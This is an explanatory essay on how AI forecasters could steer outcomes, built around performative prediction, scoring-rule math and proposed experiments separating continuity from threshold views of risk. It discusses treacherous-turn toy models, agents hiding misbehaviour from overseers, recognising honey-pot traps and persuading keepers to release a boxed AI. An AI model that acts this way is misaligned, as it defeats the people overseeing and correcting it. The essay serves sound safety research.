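# Experiments that could separate continuity from threshold views of AI answerer risk

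## AI answerers and the two views of their risk

An AI answerer is an AI system that outputs only answers, forecasts or assessments for people or programs to use. Examples include a chatbot without tools and a model that estimates the probability of a loan default or a war. An answerer doesn't send emails or move money, so it affects the world only through the people and programs that use its answers. Researchers disagree about how dangerous such a system could become as it grows more capable. This matters in practice because developers have to decide how much of the trust earned by one generation of answerers to extend to the next.

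Suppose that every morning a website publishes an AI system's probability that a certain candidate will win a mayoral election. Donors and volunteers read it because the system has a good record. If the page shows 60 per cent, they give money and time, and the candidate's real chance is 60 per cent. If it shows 20 per cent, the donors go elsewhere and the real chance is 20 per cent. Either number would be accurate, and nothing about the race that morning settles which one to publish, but the website has to publish one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions election forecasts of this kind as a way a system that only predicts could still affect events.

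### Terms for a forecast that moves its readers

The mayoral forecast is a performative prediction, meaning that it changes the probability of the event it predicts. A newspaper report that a bank will probably fail may do the same by leading depositors to withdraw their money, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the weather. Rubi and Johannes, who studied question-answering systems in the SERI MATS research programme, give the example of a highly trusted system that forecasts rising stock prices, which leads people to buy and so raises prices. They also point to betting markets on whether a named person will find a partner, where a low price may itself discourage people from dating them.

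A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have read it and acted on it. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the journey time on a coast road. If it forecasts twenty minutes, so many drivers choose the road that the trip takes forty, and if it forecasts forty, so many avoid it that the trip takes twenty. A forecast of about thirty minutes attracts just enough drivers to be correct. The coast road has one fixed point, but the mayoral race has at least two, at 20 and at 60 per cent, and problems start when there is more than one.

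Developers usually grade forecasts, and careful ones use a proper scoring rule, under which honesty earns the best expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. For example, suppose pupils taking a quiz write down how sure they are of each answer, and the teacher takes off a lot for confident mistakes and a little for hesitant ones. If the penalties are set correctly, a pupil who is 70 per cent sure does best by writing 70 per cent. In the mayoral race, however, the forecast can affect the outcome. One-sided races are easier to forecast than close ones, so a system that publishes 20 per cent will on average score better than one that publishes 60, but the lower forecast hurts the candidate's chances. Rubi and Johannes extend this worry, arguing that a system that gains from predictability gains from a more predictable world, and that the most predictable worlds may have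 no living people in them.

Leverage is how strongly an answer affects the outcome or its own grading, as set by the experimenter. A restaurant tip has much more leverage when a national newspaper prints it than when you give it to one friend. For the election site, an experimenter could vary leverage by changing how many donors see the page.

Influence-seeking means choosing an answer for its effect on the world or on later grading, and giving up some accuracy or honesty to do so. A sales manager does this when she tells head office that next quarter looks weak so that her target will be easy to beat. A performative prediction can occur without influence-seeking, since an analyst who honestly expects the bank to fail may still start the run. The mayoral race is a hard case for the definition because publishing 20 per cent gives up no accuracy. Any loss would be in honesty, because readers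 take the number as a report on the race and never learn that 60 would have been just as correct.

### From Oracle AI to Scientist AI

People who worried about very capable AI took an early interest in answerers because a machine that only talks looked easier to control than one that acts. They proposed confining such a machine to answering questions, an idea called Oracle AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. People have long disputed whether confinement helps at all, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong.

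Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gave reasons to prefer an oracle anyway. A machine without manipulators or access to a factory has far fewer ways to escape. An oracle is also easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each want their own values in an autonomous AI, but Armstrong expected them all to agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Its keepers can also add safeguards beyond the box.

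A boxed AI could still use its answers to escape. Armstrong's chief worry was social engineering, in which the system talks its keepers into giving it power or freedom. He cited a series of role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who stood to win ten dollars by refusing to let him out. Yudkowsky got out in three of the five games. The games are weak evidence about machines, but they show that gatekeepers can lose to an opponent of human intelligence. Armstrong also listed dangers that don't require persuasion. A technology that the oracle designs could contain a hidden flaw, or an economy could become so dependent on the oracle that nobody dares switch it off. Keepers could limit its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow an attack, but even these answers could steer human development.

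Armstrong warned that training an oracle on human feedback would also train it in social engineering, because it would learn which responses bring reward and build a detailed model of the people giving the reward. Developers now train chat assistants in much this way, and the assistants do show sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

Scientist AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the current programme for building an answerer without aims of its own. Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported the launch of LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to build it. While the oracle proposal put a finished superintelligence into a box, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train the system so that it is very unlikely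 to acquire preferences.

In Bengio and colleagues' design, developers first rewrite the training text so that "this drug is safe" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that this drug is safe", and the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. They then train a Predictor to estimate probabilities from a fixed body of data, and never reward it for what happened after somebody used its answers. The researchers call this consequence-invariant training. Separate program code, which auditors can inspect, handles everything that resembles action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the outer code proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a deployment layer checks the forecast against a safety limit before allowing the installation.

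The mayoral race is a fair test of such a design. In 2025 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggested asking for forecasts about an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no effect. This removes the forecast's influence, but the forecast may then be wrong about the real world, where donors do read the page. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates the effects of publishing each number, and the outer code chooses between 20 and 60 by explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. A choice is still made, but people can examine how.

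Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The proof is short and depends almost entirely on the premises that dangerous Predictors are rare among Predictors of similar accuracy and that training does not steer toward them. They support these premises with plausibility arguments, and they exclude misuse and honest mistakes. They list requirements for rewriting the training text but do not give a finished algorithm. A critic, in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, expects the programme to run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

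### The continuity view and the threshold view

On the continuity view, stronger answerers will be about as safe as present ones, or any danger will grow gradually and visibly. The best argument for this view concerns training. A system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years, will almost certainly be a powerful agent if it is competent at all. Training that grades only the answer, and ignores whatever the answer caused, does not select for skill at steering events. A participant in the online discussion of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' paper described this spectrum and placed the present reinforcement learning of language models many steps below the share-price system. If a system's place on the spectrum largely determines its danger, then making an answerer smarter without changing its place should add little risk. And if the training signal does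 make an answerer more dangerous, small and clumsy symptoms should appear well before large ones.

LawZero's position is close to one half of the continuity view, that risk grows gradually. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces both flattery and deception to the pressure created when developers train systems to imitate people and then reward them for approval. It says this pressure can scale from harmless-seeming flattery into deception or resistance to being shut down. LawZero does not find this reassuring about current assistants. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had already written that current systems tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power, and they claimed the opposite trend only for Scientist AI. The other half of the continuity view is the reassuring one, that the good behaviour of today's assistants will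 carry over. Developers assume this in practice whenever they release a successor based on its predecessor's record.

The threshold view holds that the main dangers of an answerer appear only above some high level of capability, so safety below that level is poor evidence of safety above it. A weak system that tries to manipulate its users will mostly fail, or its operators will notice and retrain it. A system clever enough to foresee this has a reason to behave well while people can check it. A safe system and an unsafe one may therefore look alike until they outclass the people checking them.

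Armstrong held this view at least about testing. He thought "honey-pots", tempting resources that the keepers leave where the system must not touch them, were important during an oracle's early development but nearly useless once it had become superintelligent, because it would recognise such an obvious trap. Another participant in the discussion of the 2025 paper made a related objection to Scientist AI. Several models of the world may fit the data equally well, and each may give perfectly consistent answers to every question we ask. A sufficiently superhuman system could choose among them, as in the choice between 20 and 60 per cent but on a much larger scale, and nobody could tell whether it was doing so.

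Armstrong's examples fit poorly with a very high threshold, though, because the gatekeepers he describes lost to a human, and an economy could become dependent on an oracle without any leap in capability. Both views also have several versions, and some versions of each predict the same behaviour from present systems.

### What a good record is worth

Armstrong described a sound way to build a track record for an oracle. People ask it only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. After it has answered, they draw a thousand answers at random and check them exhaustively. Because the sample is drawn afterwards, the system cannot behave well on the test questions alone. If all thousand answers pass, the checkers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a thousand answers are bad, for that system and that pool of questions. The check would still have about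 a 90 per cent chance of missing a system that slants one answer in ten thousand, and it does not cover questions that are too hard for people to check.

To draw a conclusion about a stronger successor from the current system's clean record, the developer must also assume one of the two views. On the continuity view, the record is the early part of a trend, so the developer can keep checking as capability rises and expect some warning if things go wrong. On the threshold view, a clean record is expected whether or not the successor is dangerous. It should therefore hardly change the developer's confidence, and they need other grounds for trust, such as an argument about how the training works or strict limits on use. More clean records of the same sort will not show which view is right, because both views predict them.

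Rubi and Johannes describe a problem that does not depend on superintelligence. Developers typically train a forecaster on historical data, which its own forecasts never affected. Such data cannot distinguish a "consequence-blind" system, which ignores the effect of its own forecast, from a "consequence-aware" one, which considers that effect when choosing what to publish. The two could score identically on a century of past elections, then give different forecasts once donors start reading them. Experimenters can test for this difference now by putting present models in situations where the forecast does change the outcome. Finding influence-seeking would be more informative than failing to find it. Bengio and colleagues concede that a search for dangerous Predictors could refute their claim that these are rare, but could not by itself certify it. Similarly, a search that finds no influence-seeking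 would not by itself establish its absence.

### Incentive, ability and disposition

Whether an answerer would gain from influencing people, whether it could influence them and whether it is inclined to are separate questions. A waiter, for example, may know that an expensive bottle brings a bigger tip, and may be a persuasive talker, but still recommend the cheaper house red.

The incentive comes from the situation, which includes the scoring rule, the readers and how they react, so it would exist even if a coin toss produced the answers. Ability is the model's capacity to work out how readers will respond, find the answer that moves them and be believed. Disposition is what the model tends to do when influence would be rewarded and is within its power. LawZero similarly divides agency into affordances (what a system is in a position to affect), goal-directedness and intelligence. It treats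 each as a matter of degree and hopes to restrict the first two while increasing intelligence. Goal-directedness is close to disposition, and intelligence accounts for much of ability. Affordances are closer to leverage than to incentive, because a system can be in a position to influence an election without gaining anything by it.

It is easy to measure a model's incentive, ability or disposition to steer and report it as one of the others. Calculating that the scoring rule favours 20 per cent over 60 establishes an incentive, but not that any actual model would respond to it. A model that writes a persuasive campaign speech on request has shown ability, but not that it would slant a forecast unasked. The result most easily misread is an honest number from a weak model when a slanted one would have scored better. The model may have no inclination to steer, or it may have failed to work out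 what the donors would do. On the continuity view, training largely fixes the disposition and growing ability amplifies it, so present models should show traces of it. On the threshold view, the disposition may be absent or hidden until the model is able enough to make steering worthwhile. An honest number from a model that could not have found the better-scoring lie is compatible with both views.

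## What each view predicts before superhuman systems exist

No experiment can refute either view in its loose form. Any result from present models is compatible with expecting danger at some unspecified level above the best of them, or with expecting stronger answerers to be "about as safe". Before running an experiment, researchers therefore have to write down which results would count against which claim. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of manipulation by leading language models, registered seven families of predictions in this way. One was that every model would manipulate less than 5 per cent of the time under a prompt that prohibited it. Because this prediction specified a rate, a condition and a list of models, results could contradict it, and on some tasks they did.

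Stated this carefully, the threshold view splits into three versions and the continuity view into two claims.

### Three versions of the threshold view

On the reader-prediction version, a model does not gain from influencing its readers until it can predict them well. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasters that can gain by changing the outcome. It assumes that the forecaster knows its reaction function, which gives the real probability of an event for each possible forecast. A real model has to guess this function, and a wrong guess lowers its score.

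In the mayoral race, suppose the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the result, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. If the candidate's real chance is 60 per cent, publishing 60 carries an average penalty of 0.24. Publishing 20 lowers the average penalty to 0.16 if donors read the forecast and desert her, reducing her chance to 20 per cent, but raises it to 0.40 if they ignore it. A system should therefore expect a lower penalty from publishing 20 only if it is more than two-thirds sure the donors will react. If that confidence rose smoothly from 50 to 80 per cent over several generations of a score-seeking system, the published number would stay at 60 until confidence passed two-thirds and then drop to 20, although the system's aim had not changed.

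On the waiting version, a model with a goal of its own acts on that goal only when it expects to succeed. Writers on AI risk call this the treacherous turn, after a scenario in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that some problems may first appear only in fully dangerous conditions. His example is a system that judges it could defeat its makers. Researchers can stage an imitation of that situation for a weaker model, but he expects fixes trained on the imitation to fail in a superintelligence.

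An answerer's goal could be smaller, however. A model might expect to get away with one slanted forecast long before it could get away with anything larger, so part of the waiting version can be tested now.

On the abrupt version, goals of this kind form suddenly at some level of capability, and a model below that level has no such goals to hide. Yudkowsky's main evidence for sudden breaks is human history. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and the technologies that most disrupted this, including contraception, arrived late and close together. This is a single case, and nobody was supervising natural selection. Even *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, though it doubts they will be enough. Contraception also gave people a new option more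 than a new desire, so it is better evidence for abrupt changes in behaviour than in goals.

### Toy models of an agent that waits

*A toy model of the treacherous turn* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the waiting version as a small video game. An agent wants hearts, which a shopkeeper gives it from a machine in exchange for dropping crystals into a hole. The agent could get more hearts by seizing the machine, so the shopkeeper surrounds himself and the machine with ice and keeps a kill button. Some of the crystals are also behind ice, and to reach them the agent needs a bow that can also kill the shopkeeper.

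Armstrong listed what has to be true before the agent turns on the shopkeeper. It must be able to overcome him, know that it can, and want to. The shopkeeper must be unaware of all this, and the agent must know that he is unaware. Until then, the agent has reason to keep delivering crystals regardless of its goals, so Armstrong thought a weak agent's cooperation was no sign of safety.

Armstrong also described how an agent could reach this point without setting out to deceive anyone. Suppose that agents who are slightly rude to other characters collect crystals faster, but the shopkeeper shuts down any agent he catches being rude. The agents that prosper will be rude in ways he cannot detect. Further selection improves their concealment, which can later hide something worse. Armstrong listed seven assumptions that this story needs and warned that such a simple game can mislead. For instance,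 keeping the bow away from the shopkeeper looks like a safeguard in the game, but it would not work in a world with countless possible weapons.

Two years later, Trazzi (2018), in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, programmed a version of the game with rounds of 200 steps. For the first 100 steps, the agent had a weak bow that killed the shopkeeper half the time, and it lost ten points for each failed shot at him. For the last 100, its bow never failed. A heart was worth one point, and collecting it reset the map. After 2,000 rounds, the agent delivered crystals while it had the weak bow and killed the shopkeeper once it had the strong one.

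The rewards explain the flip. With the weak bow, the agent would on average fail once before killing the shopkeeper, so it would lose about ten points to reach a heart worth one. With the strong bow, it would lose almost nothing by killing him. Trazzi acknowledged that his agent had neither modelled the shopkeeper nor concealed any intentions. Commenters added that the program had simply given the agent its new power, and that the agent had learned the benefits of betrayal by repeatedly betraying the shopkeeper in training.

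One commenter thought the game fitted a rival prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a system with bad values will reveal them before it can hide them. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* calls this a "sordid stumble". The commenter had a point, since anyone watching the training would have seen the agent attack the shopkeeper well before it settled into good behaviour with the weak bow.

Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Trazzi's agent had memorised one exact sequence of moves and failed badly when started from a different square. They shuffled the layout, changed the rewards so that betrayal scored higher once the agent had the strong bow, and trained a neural network by trial and error. The network learned to deliver crystals, stopped exploring and never discovered that betrayal scored higher.

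Ashcraft and colleagues produced the flip only by training the network for it. They rewarded only deliveries in games without the strong bow, and only killing the shopkeeper and taking hearts in games with it. They then tested one such network by giving it the strong bow partway through a game. In 88 of 100 games, it held its fire before getting the bow and shot the shopkeeper afterwards.

A neural network can therefore hold both behaviours and switch between them on a cue. Experimenters could use such a network as a positive control, a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that they can check whether a test detects it. The experiments do not show that ordinary training produces the switch. The failure to find it is also weak evidence about language models, which can work out from a description that betrayal would benefit them and need not discover this by chance.

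### Two claims within the continuity view

The persistence claim is that the safe dispositions of present answerers will carry over to stronger ones. A commenter in the online discussion of *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that conditions where mistakes are survivable differ from conditions where they are not, but suggests that the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But an American hairdryer may burn out in an Australian socket, where the voltage is about twice as high. The comparison raises the question of whether greater capability changes something that safe dispositions depend on, as the higher voltage does for the hairdryer.

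*IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* offers a reason to expect persistence for answerers in particular. It distinguishes prediction from steering and finds strong hints in recent AI development that prediction can improve a great deal without much more desire to do anything else. It also notes that much of the progress in steering came from developers' deliberate work on it.

On the continuity view, influence-seeking, if it comes, will rise gradually and visibly. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a review quoted in *A Reply to MacAskill*, imagines people first aligning or controlling a system somewhat short of general human ability, then using its help with the next system, and so on. This works best if each system gives some warning about its successor. *A Reply to MacAskill* objects that a smooth curve of ability need not produce a smooth curve of practical power. The forecaster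 that suddenly drops from 60 to 20 per cent is a small example of this. Influence-seeking could also rise gradually without being visible, if models got better at keeping it out of the measurements.

People on both sides have reasons to run experiments now. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the reviewer Clara Collier, who writes that most people working on the problem expect enough continuity with existing systems to make present work useful. The defender of Yudkowsky and Soares replies that the two consider present work insufficient rather than irrelevant. Yudkowsky allows that deliberately producing a future problem early would help if researchers foresaw the right problems, managed to produce them and found solutions that still worked later, but he thinks this sounds hard.

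### Predictions for present models

Suppose an experimenter tests today's best answerer and finds almost no influence-seeking. On the persistence claim, the model is safe and its successors will be too. On the gradual claim, influence-seeking is low now but will increase in later models. The model may also be unable to predict its readers, be waiting for a better chance to influence them, or be below the level at which goals form. All of these explanations fit the result, and adding more questions to the test would not rule any of them out.

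A more informative experiment would measure how far each model's forecasts shift when more readers give them more leverage, and compare these shifts across models of increasing capability. If raising the number of donors who see the mayoral forecast from ten to a thousand shifted a weak model's forecast by one point, a middling model's by two and a strong model's by four, that would suggest a gradual rise. Shifts of zero, zero and four would suggest a threshold between the middling model and the strong one, though three models are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Measuring the shift also removes constant bias, a common source of error. A model that always underestimates the candidate by five points might appear to be steering the race, but its error would be the same for ten donors as for a thousand, so it would not affect the measured shift.

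Experimenters also need to fix the range of leverage in advance. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* varied how far the prompt discouraged or encouraged manipulation, and ranked the models by how strongly they responded. On two tasks, a debate and a committee, the ranking over the full range of prompts differed from the ranking over the middle three.

The table gives each version's prediction for four kinds of experiment:

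- In a graded-leverage test, the experimenter raises the influence of the answer and leaves the model to work out how readers will react.
- In a supplied-knowledge test, the experimenter tells the model how much influence it has and how readers will react.
- In a consequence test, the experimenter changes what an answer would bring about but keeps the evidence and the scoring the same.
- For a scaling trend, the experimenter repeats the leverage test on more and more capable models.

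A "shift" is a change in the answer that increases its influence or improves its score at the expense of honesty. A dagger (†) marks a cell where a threshold version and the persistence claim predict the same result, so the test cannot distinguish them.

| Version | Graded leverage | Supplied knowledge of influence | Consequence tests | Scaling trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: reader prediction | No shift while readers are hard to predict † | A shift appears once the model knows how readers react | No favoured outcome † | Flat, then a jump, which comes earlier when readers are easy to predict |
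| Threshold: waiting | No shift while success is doubtful † | A shift only if the model expects to succeed unnoticed | No favoured outcome while success is doubtful † | Flat until success looks likely † |
| Threshold: abrupt goals | No shift below the critical level † | No shift below the critical level † | No favoured outcome below the critical level † | Flat up to the critical level †, then a jump |
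| Continuity: persistence | No shift | No shift | No favoured outcome | Flat throughout |
| Continuity: gradual rise | A small shift that grows with leverage | A larger shift than without the knowledge | A weak but consistent favourite | A steady rise |

Nine of the twelve threshold cells carry a dagger. The reader-prediction version is the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can give the model its reaction function and see whether the honest answers stop. The waiting version is harder to test because the model must believe it can succeed unnoticed, and a model that recognises the test may not believe this. The abrupt version can't be tested unless the critical level falls within the range covered by the models tested, so its supporters should say in advance where they expect that level to be.

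The words "if it comes" could also make the gradual claim impossible to refute, because a flat trend might only mean that the rise has not begun. The table therefore assumes that it has. Under that assumption, a flat trend across models of very different capability would count against the gradual claim, but it would not favor persistence over an abrupt change later.

### How far one result should move a reader

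The predictions become more useful when people attach probabilities to them. Suppose everyone agrees beforehand to test whether the strongest model's forecasts respond at least twice as much to leverage as the weakest model's. A supporter of the gradual claim gives this result a probability of 0.6, and a supporter of the abrupt version gives it 0.2. If the result appears, the odds in favour of the gradual claim triple. A reader who considered only these two possibilities, and thought them equally likely, would go from 50 to 75 per cent, while one who began at 10 per cent would reach only 25. If the result does not appear, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, so the odds halve and the first reader would drop from 50 to about 33 per cent.

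In a cell marked with a dagger, the expected result might have a probability of 0.95 under both views. The likelihood ratio is then one, so seeing that result doesn't change the odds between them.

Probabilities for a whole view can hide what an experiment would reveal about its parts. Suppose an experiment finds that a model's forecasts shift once it knows how its readers react. The probability of this result might be 0.8 under the reader-prediction version, 0.3 under the waiting version and 0.1 under the abrupt version, which average 0.4. It might be 0.1 under the persistence claim and 0.7 under the gradual claim, which also average 0.4. If the parts of each view were weighted equally, the result would leave the odds between the two views unchanged, but it would multiply the odds of the reader-prediction version against the abrupt version by eight.

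Two independent results that each triple the odds would together multiply them by nine, but results are often less independent than they look. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, the two families of predictions that failed most often both failed on the same kind of task, where prompts gave the researchers little clean control over manipulation. The paper treats both sets of failures as signs of this one difference between tasks. Two leverage tests on sibling models, with the same readers and nearly the same prompts, could likewise provide little more evidence than one test.

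## How a score-maximising forecaster responds to its own influence

When a model's forecasts shift as its leverage rises, experimenters need benchmarks to compare the shift with. One is an imaginary forecaster that knows exactly how its readers will react and always publishes the forecast with the highest expected score. The other is a forecaster that always publishes a fixed point.

Suppose a crowdfunding site publishes the probability that an appeal to mend a village hall roof will reach its target. People like to back appeals that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast brings in more money and raises the real chance.

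### The score and the reaction function

The quadratic score grades a forecast p, which is a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If the real probabilities are q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = 2p·q − |p|²

To find p·q, multiply the forecast and real probabilities of each outcome and add up the products. The term |p|² is the sum of the squared forecast probabilities. If the appeal's real chance is 60 per cent, the honest forecast of 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.52, higher than the 0.50 for a forecast of 70 per cent. With two outcomes, this score is one minus twice the squared penalty from the mayoral race, so both rank forecasts the same way.

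As in the mayoral race, even an honest forecaster scores better on questions where one outcome is much more likely. An honest forecast of 90% scores 0.82 on average, compared with 0.52 for an honest forecast of 60%.

Let f be the reaction function, so that f(p) gives the real probabilities once the site has published p. A fixed point satisfies f(p) = p. The score-maximising report is the p that maximises S(p, f(p)), because the forecast is graded and also influences the outcome. Every continuous reaction function has at least one fixed point, and some have several, as in the mayoral race or the bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues use as an example. There is only one if a change in the forecast always moves the real probabilities by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

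### How far the best report is from an honest one

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the conflict. Under such a rule, honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. For any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, they showed how to construct a reaction function that has no other fixed point and dampens the forecast's influence, but under which a dishonest report still scores higher.

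If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family, then with probability one the best report is not a fixed point, unless that report gives some outcome zero probability. At a fixed point, a tiny change in the forecast barely reduces accuracy. The same change usually makes the outcome slightly more or less predictable, so a small step in the right direction raises the score. A fixed point is best only where the effect on predictability also happens to vanish.

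The researchers set an upper limit on the error, which is the gap between the published forecast and the real probabilities. Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, the error is at most half the leverage. If ten extra points of forecast add at most 2.5 points to the real chance, the leverage is 0.25 and the error is at most 12.5 points. The forecast can be further than that from the fixed point, because the real chance moves with the forecast. Dividing the error limit by one minus the leverage gives the limit on that distance, about 16.7 points here.

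In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, the worst errors reached this ceiling for every leverage up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 random reaction functions and five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the forecast and real probabilities, so a forecast seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another has an error of about 0.1. The average error was 0.100, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs exceeded 0.138. Error correlated somewhat more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). These random functions do not describe any real readership, so the figures are a poor guide to the errors a deployed forecaster would make.

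Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes under these rules vary enormously with the probability. A model trained on such a rule might forecast well at probabilities near two-thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given maximum leverage.

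### The curve for two outcomes

We derived the calculation below from Oesterheld and colleagues' definitions. Chan (2022) had already published a more general formula that reduces to the same result, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

Let x be the published probability that the roof appeal succeeds, y its real probability, x* the fixed point and a the leverage. Suppose the reaction function is a straight line:

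y = x* + a(x − x*)

If the site publishes x*, the real chance is x*. Each point added to the forecast adds a points to the real chance. Putting the two outcomes into the quadratic score gives

S = 1 + 4xy − 2y − 2x²

As x increases, S changes at the rate 4(y − x) + 4a(x − ½). The first term rewards accuracy, and it favours moving the forecast towards the real chance. The second rewards predictability. It favours moving the forecast away from 50 per cent, and it grows with leverage. The best report is where they cancel, so x − y = a(x − ½). Substituting for y and solving gives, for a below 0.5,

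x = (2x*(1 − a) − a) / (2 − 4a)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best report is whichever of those limits is nearer. Equivalently, the formula multiplies the distance between the fixed point and even odds by (1 − a)/(1 − 2a). With a fixed point of 60 per cent and a leverage of 0.25, the multiplier is 1.5, so ten points above even odds become fifteen and the best report is 65 per cent.

When a is above 0.5, the graph of the score against x curves upwards, so the formula gives the worst report instead of the best. The best report is then 1 if the fixed point is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below.

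| Leverage a | Best report, x* = 0.6 | Real chance that follows | Average squared penalty (0.24 if honest) | Best report, x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.601 | 0.2399 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.2388 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.2320 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.2200 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.1600 | 0 or 1 |

With a fixed point of 0.6, the score-maximising report reaches 1 at a leverage of 4/9 (about 0.44). An honest forecaster would publish 0.6 in every row.

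Dishonesty improves the score very little at low leverage. At a leverage of 0.1, the best report lowers the average penalty by about one part in two thousand compared with an honest one. A forecaster that maximises its score only roughly might never find such a small gain, so a flat response at low leverage is weak evidence about its aims.

Plotting the error is also misleading. The error grows to 22 points at a leverage of 0.45 and then shrinks, because the forecast cannot rise above 100 per cent and the real chance keeps climbing towards it. At a leverage of 0.9, the site would publish 100 per cent and the real chance would be 96 per cent. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the forecaster had become more honest. Measuring the distance between the report and the fixed point avoids this mistake.

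The direction of the shift depends on how readers respond to the forecast. Chan also modelled forecasts that partly defeat themselves, such as a prediction of near-certain victory that leads a candidate's supporters to stay at home, and found that the score-maximising forecaster then understates its confidence. The straight-line formula gives the same result when the leverage is negative. With a fixed point of 60 per cent and a leverage of −0.5, the best report is 57.5 per cent. A test that counted only exaggeration as influence-seeking would miss this understatement.

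Chan also examined audits that penalise misreporting, with an expected penalty that grows with the square of the misreport. At a leverage of 0.4, a penalty of 0.8 times the squared misreport would lower the best report from 80 to 64. Larger penalties bring it closer to 60, but no finite penalty makes it reach 60. An auditor would also need some idea of the honest answer, and Chan thought it unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

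### Smooth and sudden shifts from the same aim

The two fixed points in the table produce different curves. With x* = 0.6, the best report rises smoothly as leverage increases, slowly at first and then steeply. With x* = 0.5, it does not change until leverage reaches 0.5, where every report earns the same score. Just above that leverage, the best report jumps to either 0 or 1, which score equally well. The forecaster has the same aim and knowledge of its readers in both cases.

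The threshold view concerns what happens as models become more capable, and here capability has not changed, so a jump along the leverage axis is not evidence for it. A smooth rise with leverage is equally poor evidence for the continuity view. Questions with a fixed point at even odds are also poor tests at low leverage, because an honest forecaster and a score-maximising one both answer 50%.

When the fixed point is near 50 per cent, the best report can appear to jump as leverage rises, even though the curve is continuous. With a fixed point of 51 per cent, the best report is only about 56 per cent at a leverage of 0.45, but it reaches 100 per cent just before 0.5. An experiment that raised leverage in steps of 0.05 would show a jump of more than 40 points between 0.45 and 0.5.

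The shape of the response also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and developers use the same rule to train language models to predict text. With this score and a fixed point of 50 per cent, the best report stays at 50 until the leverage reaches 0.5, then moves away quickly but without a jump, to about 62 or 38 at 0.51 and about 84 or 16 at 0.6. With a fixed point of 60, the best reports under the logarithmic and quadratic scores are nearly the same at a leverage of 0.25, but at 0.4 they are about 73 and 80 respectively. An experimenter has to tell the model which rule applies and compare its answers with the curve for that rule.

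Real models have only uncertain estimates of their leverage. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a forecaster can account for this uncertainty by averaging over the possible reaction functions. If these are straight lines, a forecaster that assigns equal probability to leverages of 0.8 and zero should act as if its leverage were 0.4. Suppose the true leverage is 0.8, the fixed point is 50 per cent, and successive models assign increasingly high probability to people reading the forecast. Under the quadratic score, the published number would stay at 50 until that probability passed 62.5 per cent, then jump to 0 or 100. Like the mayoral forecaster's drop from 60 to 20, this jump would come with growing capability, so it would support the reader-prediction version of the threshold view but not the abrupt version.

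### Training targets that favour fixed points

Everything so far assumes a forecaster that maximises its score with its own influence included, but some training methods aim for performative stability instead. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better in the world it produced. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. In the roof example, the search for the best x holds the real chance y fixed, so the second term of the slope disappears and only the accuracy term remains.

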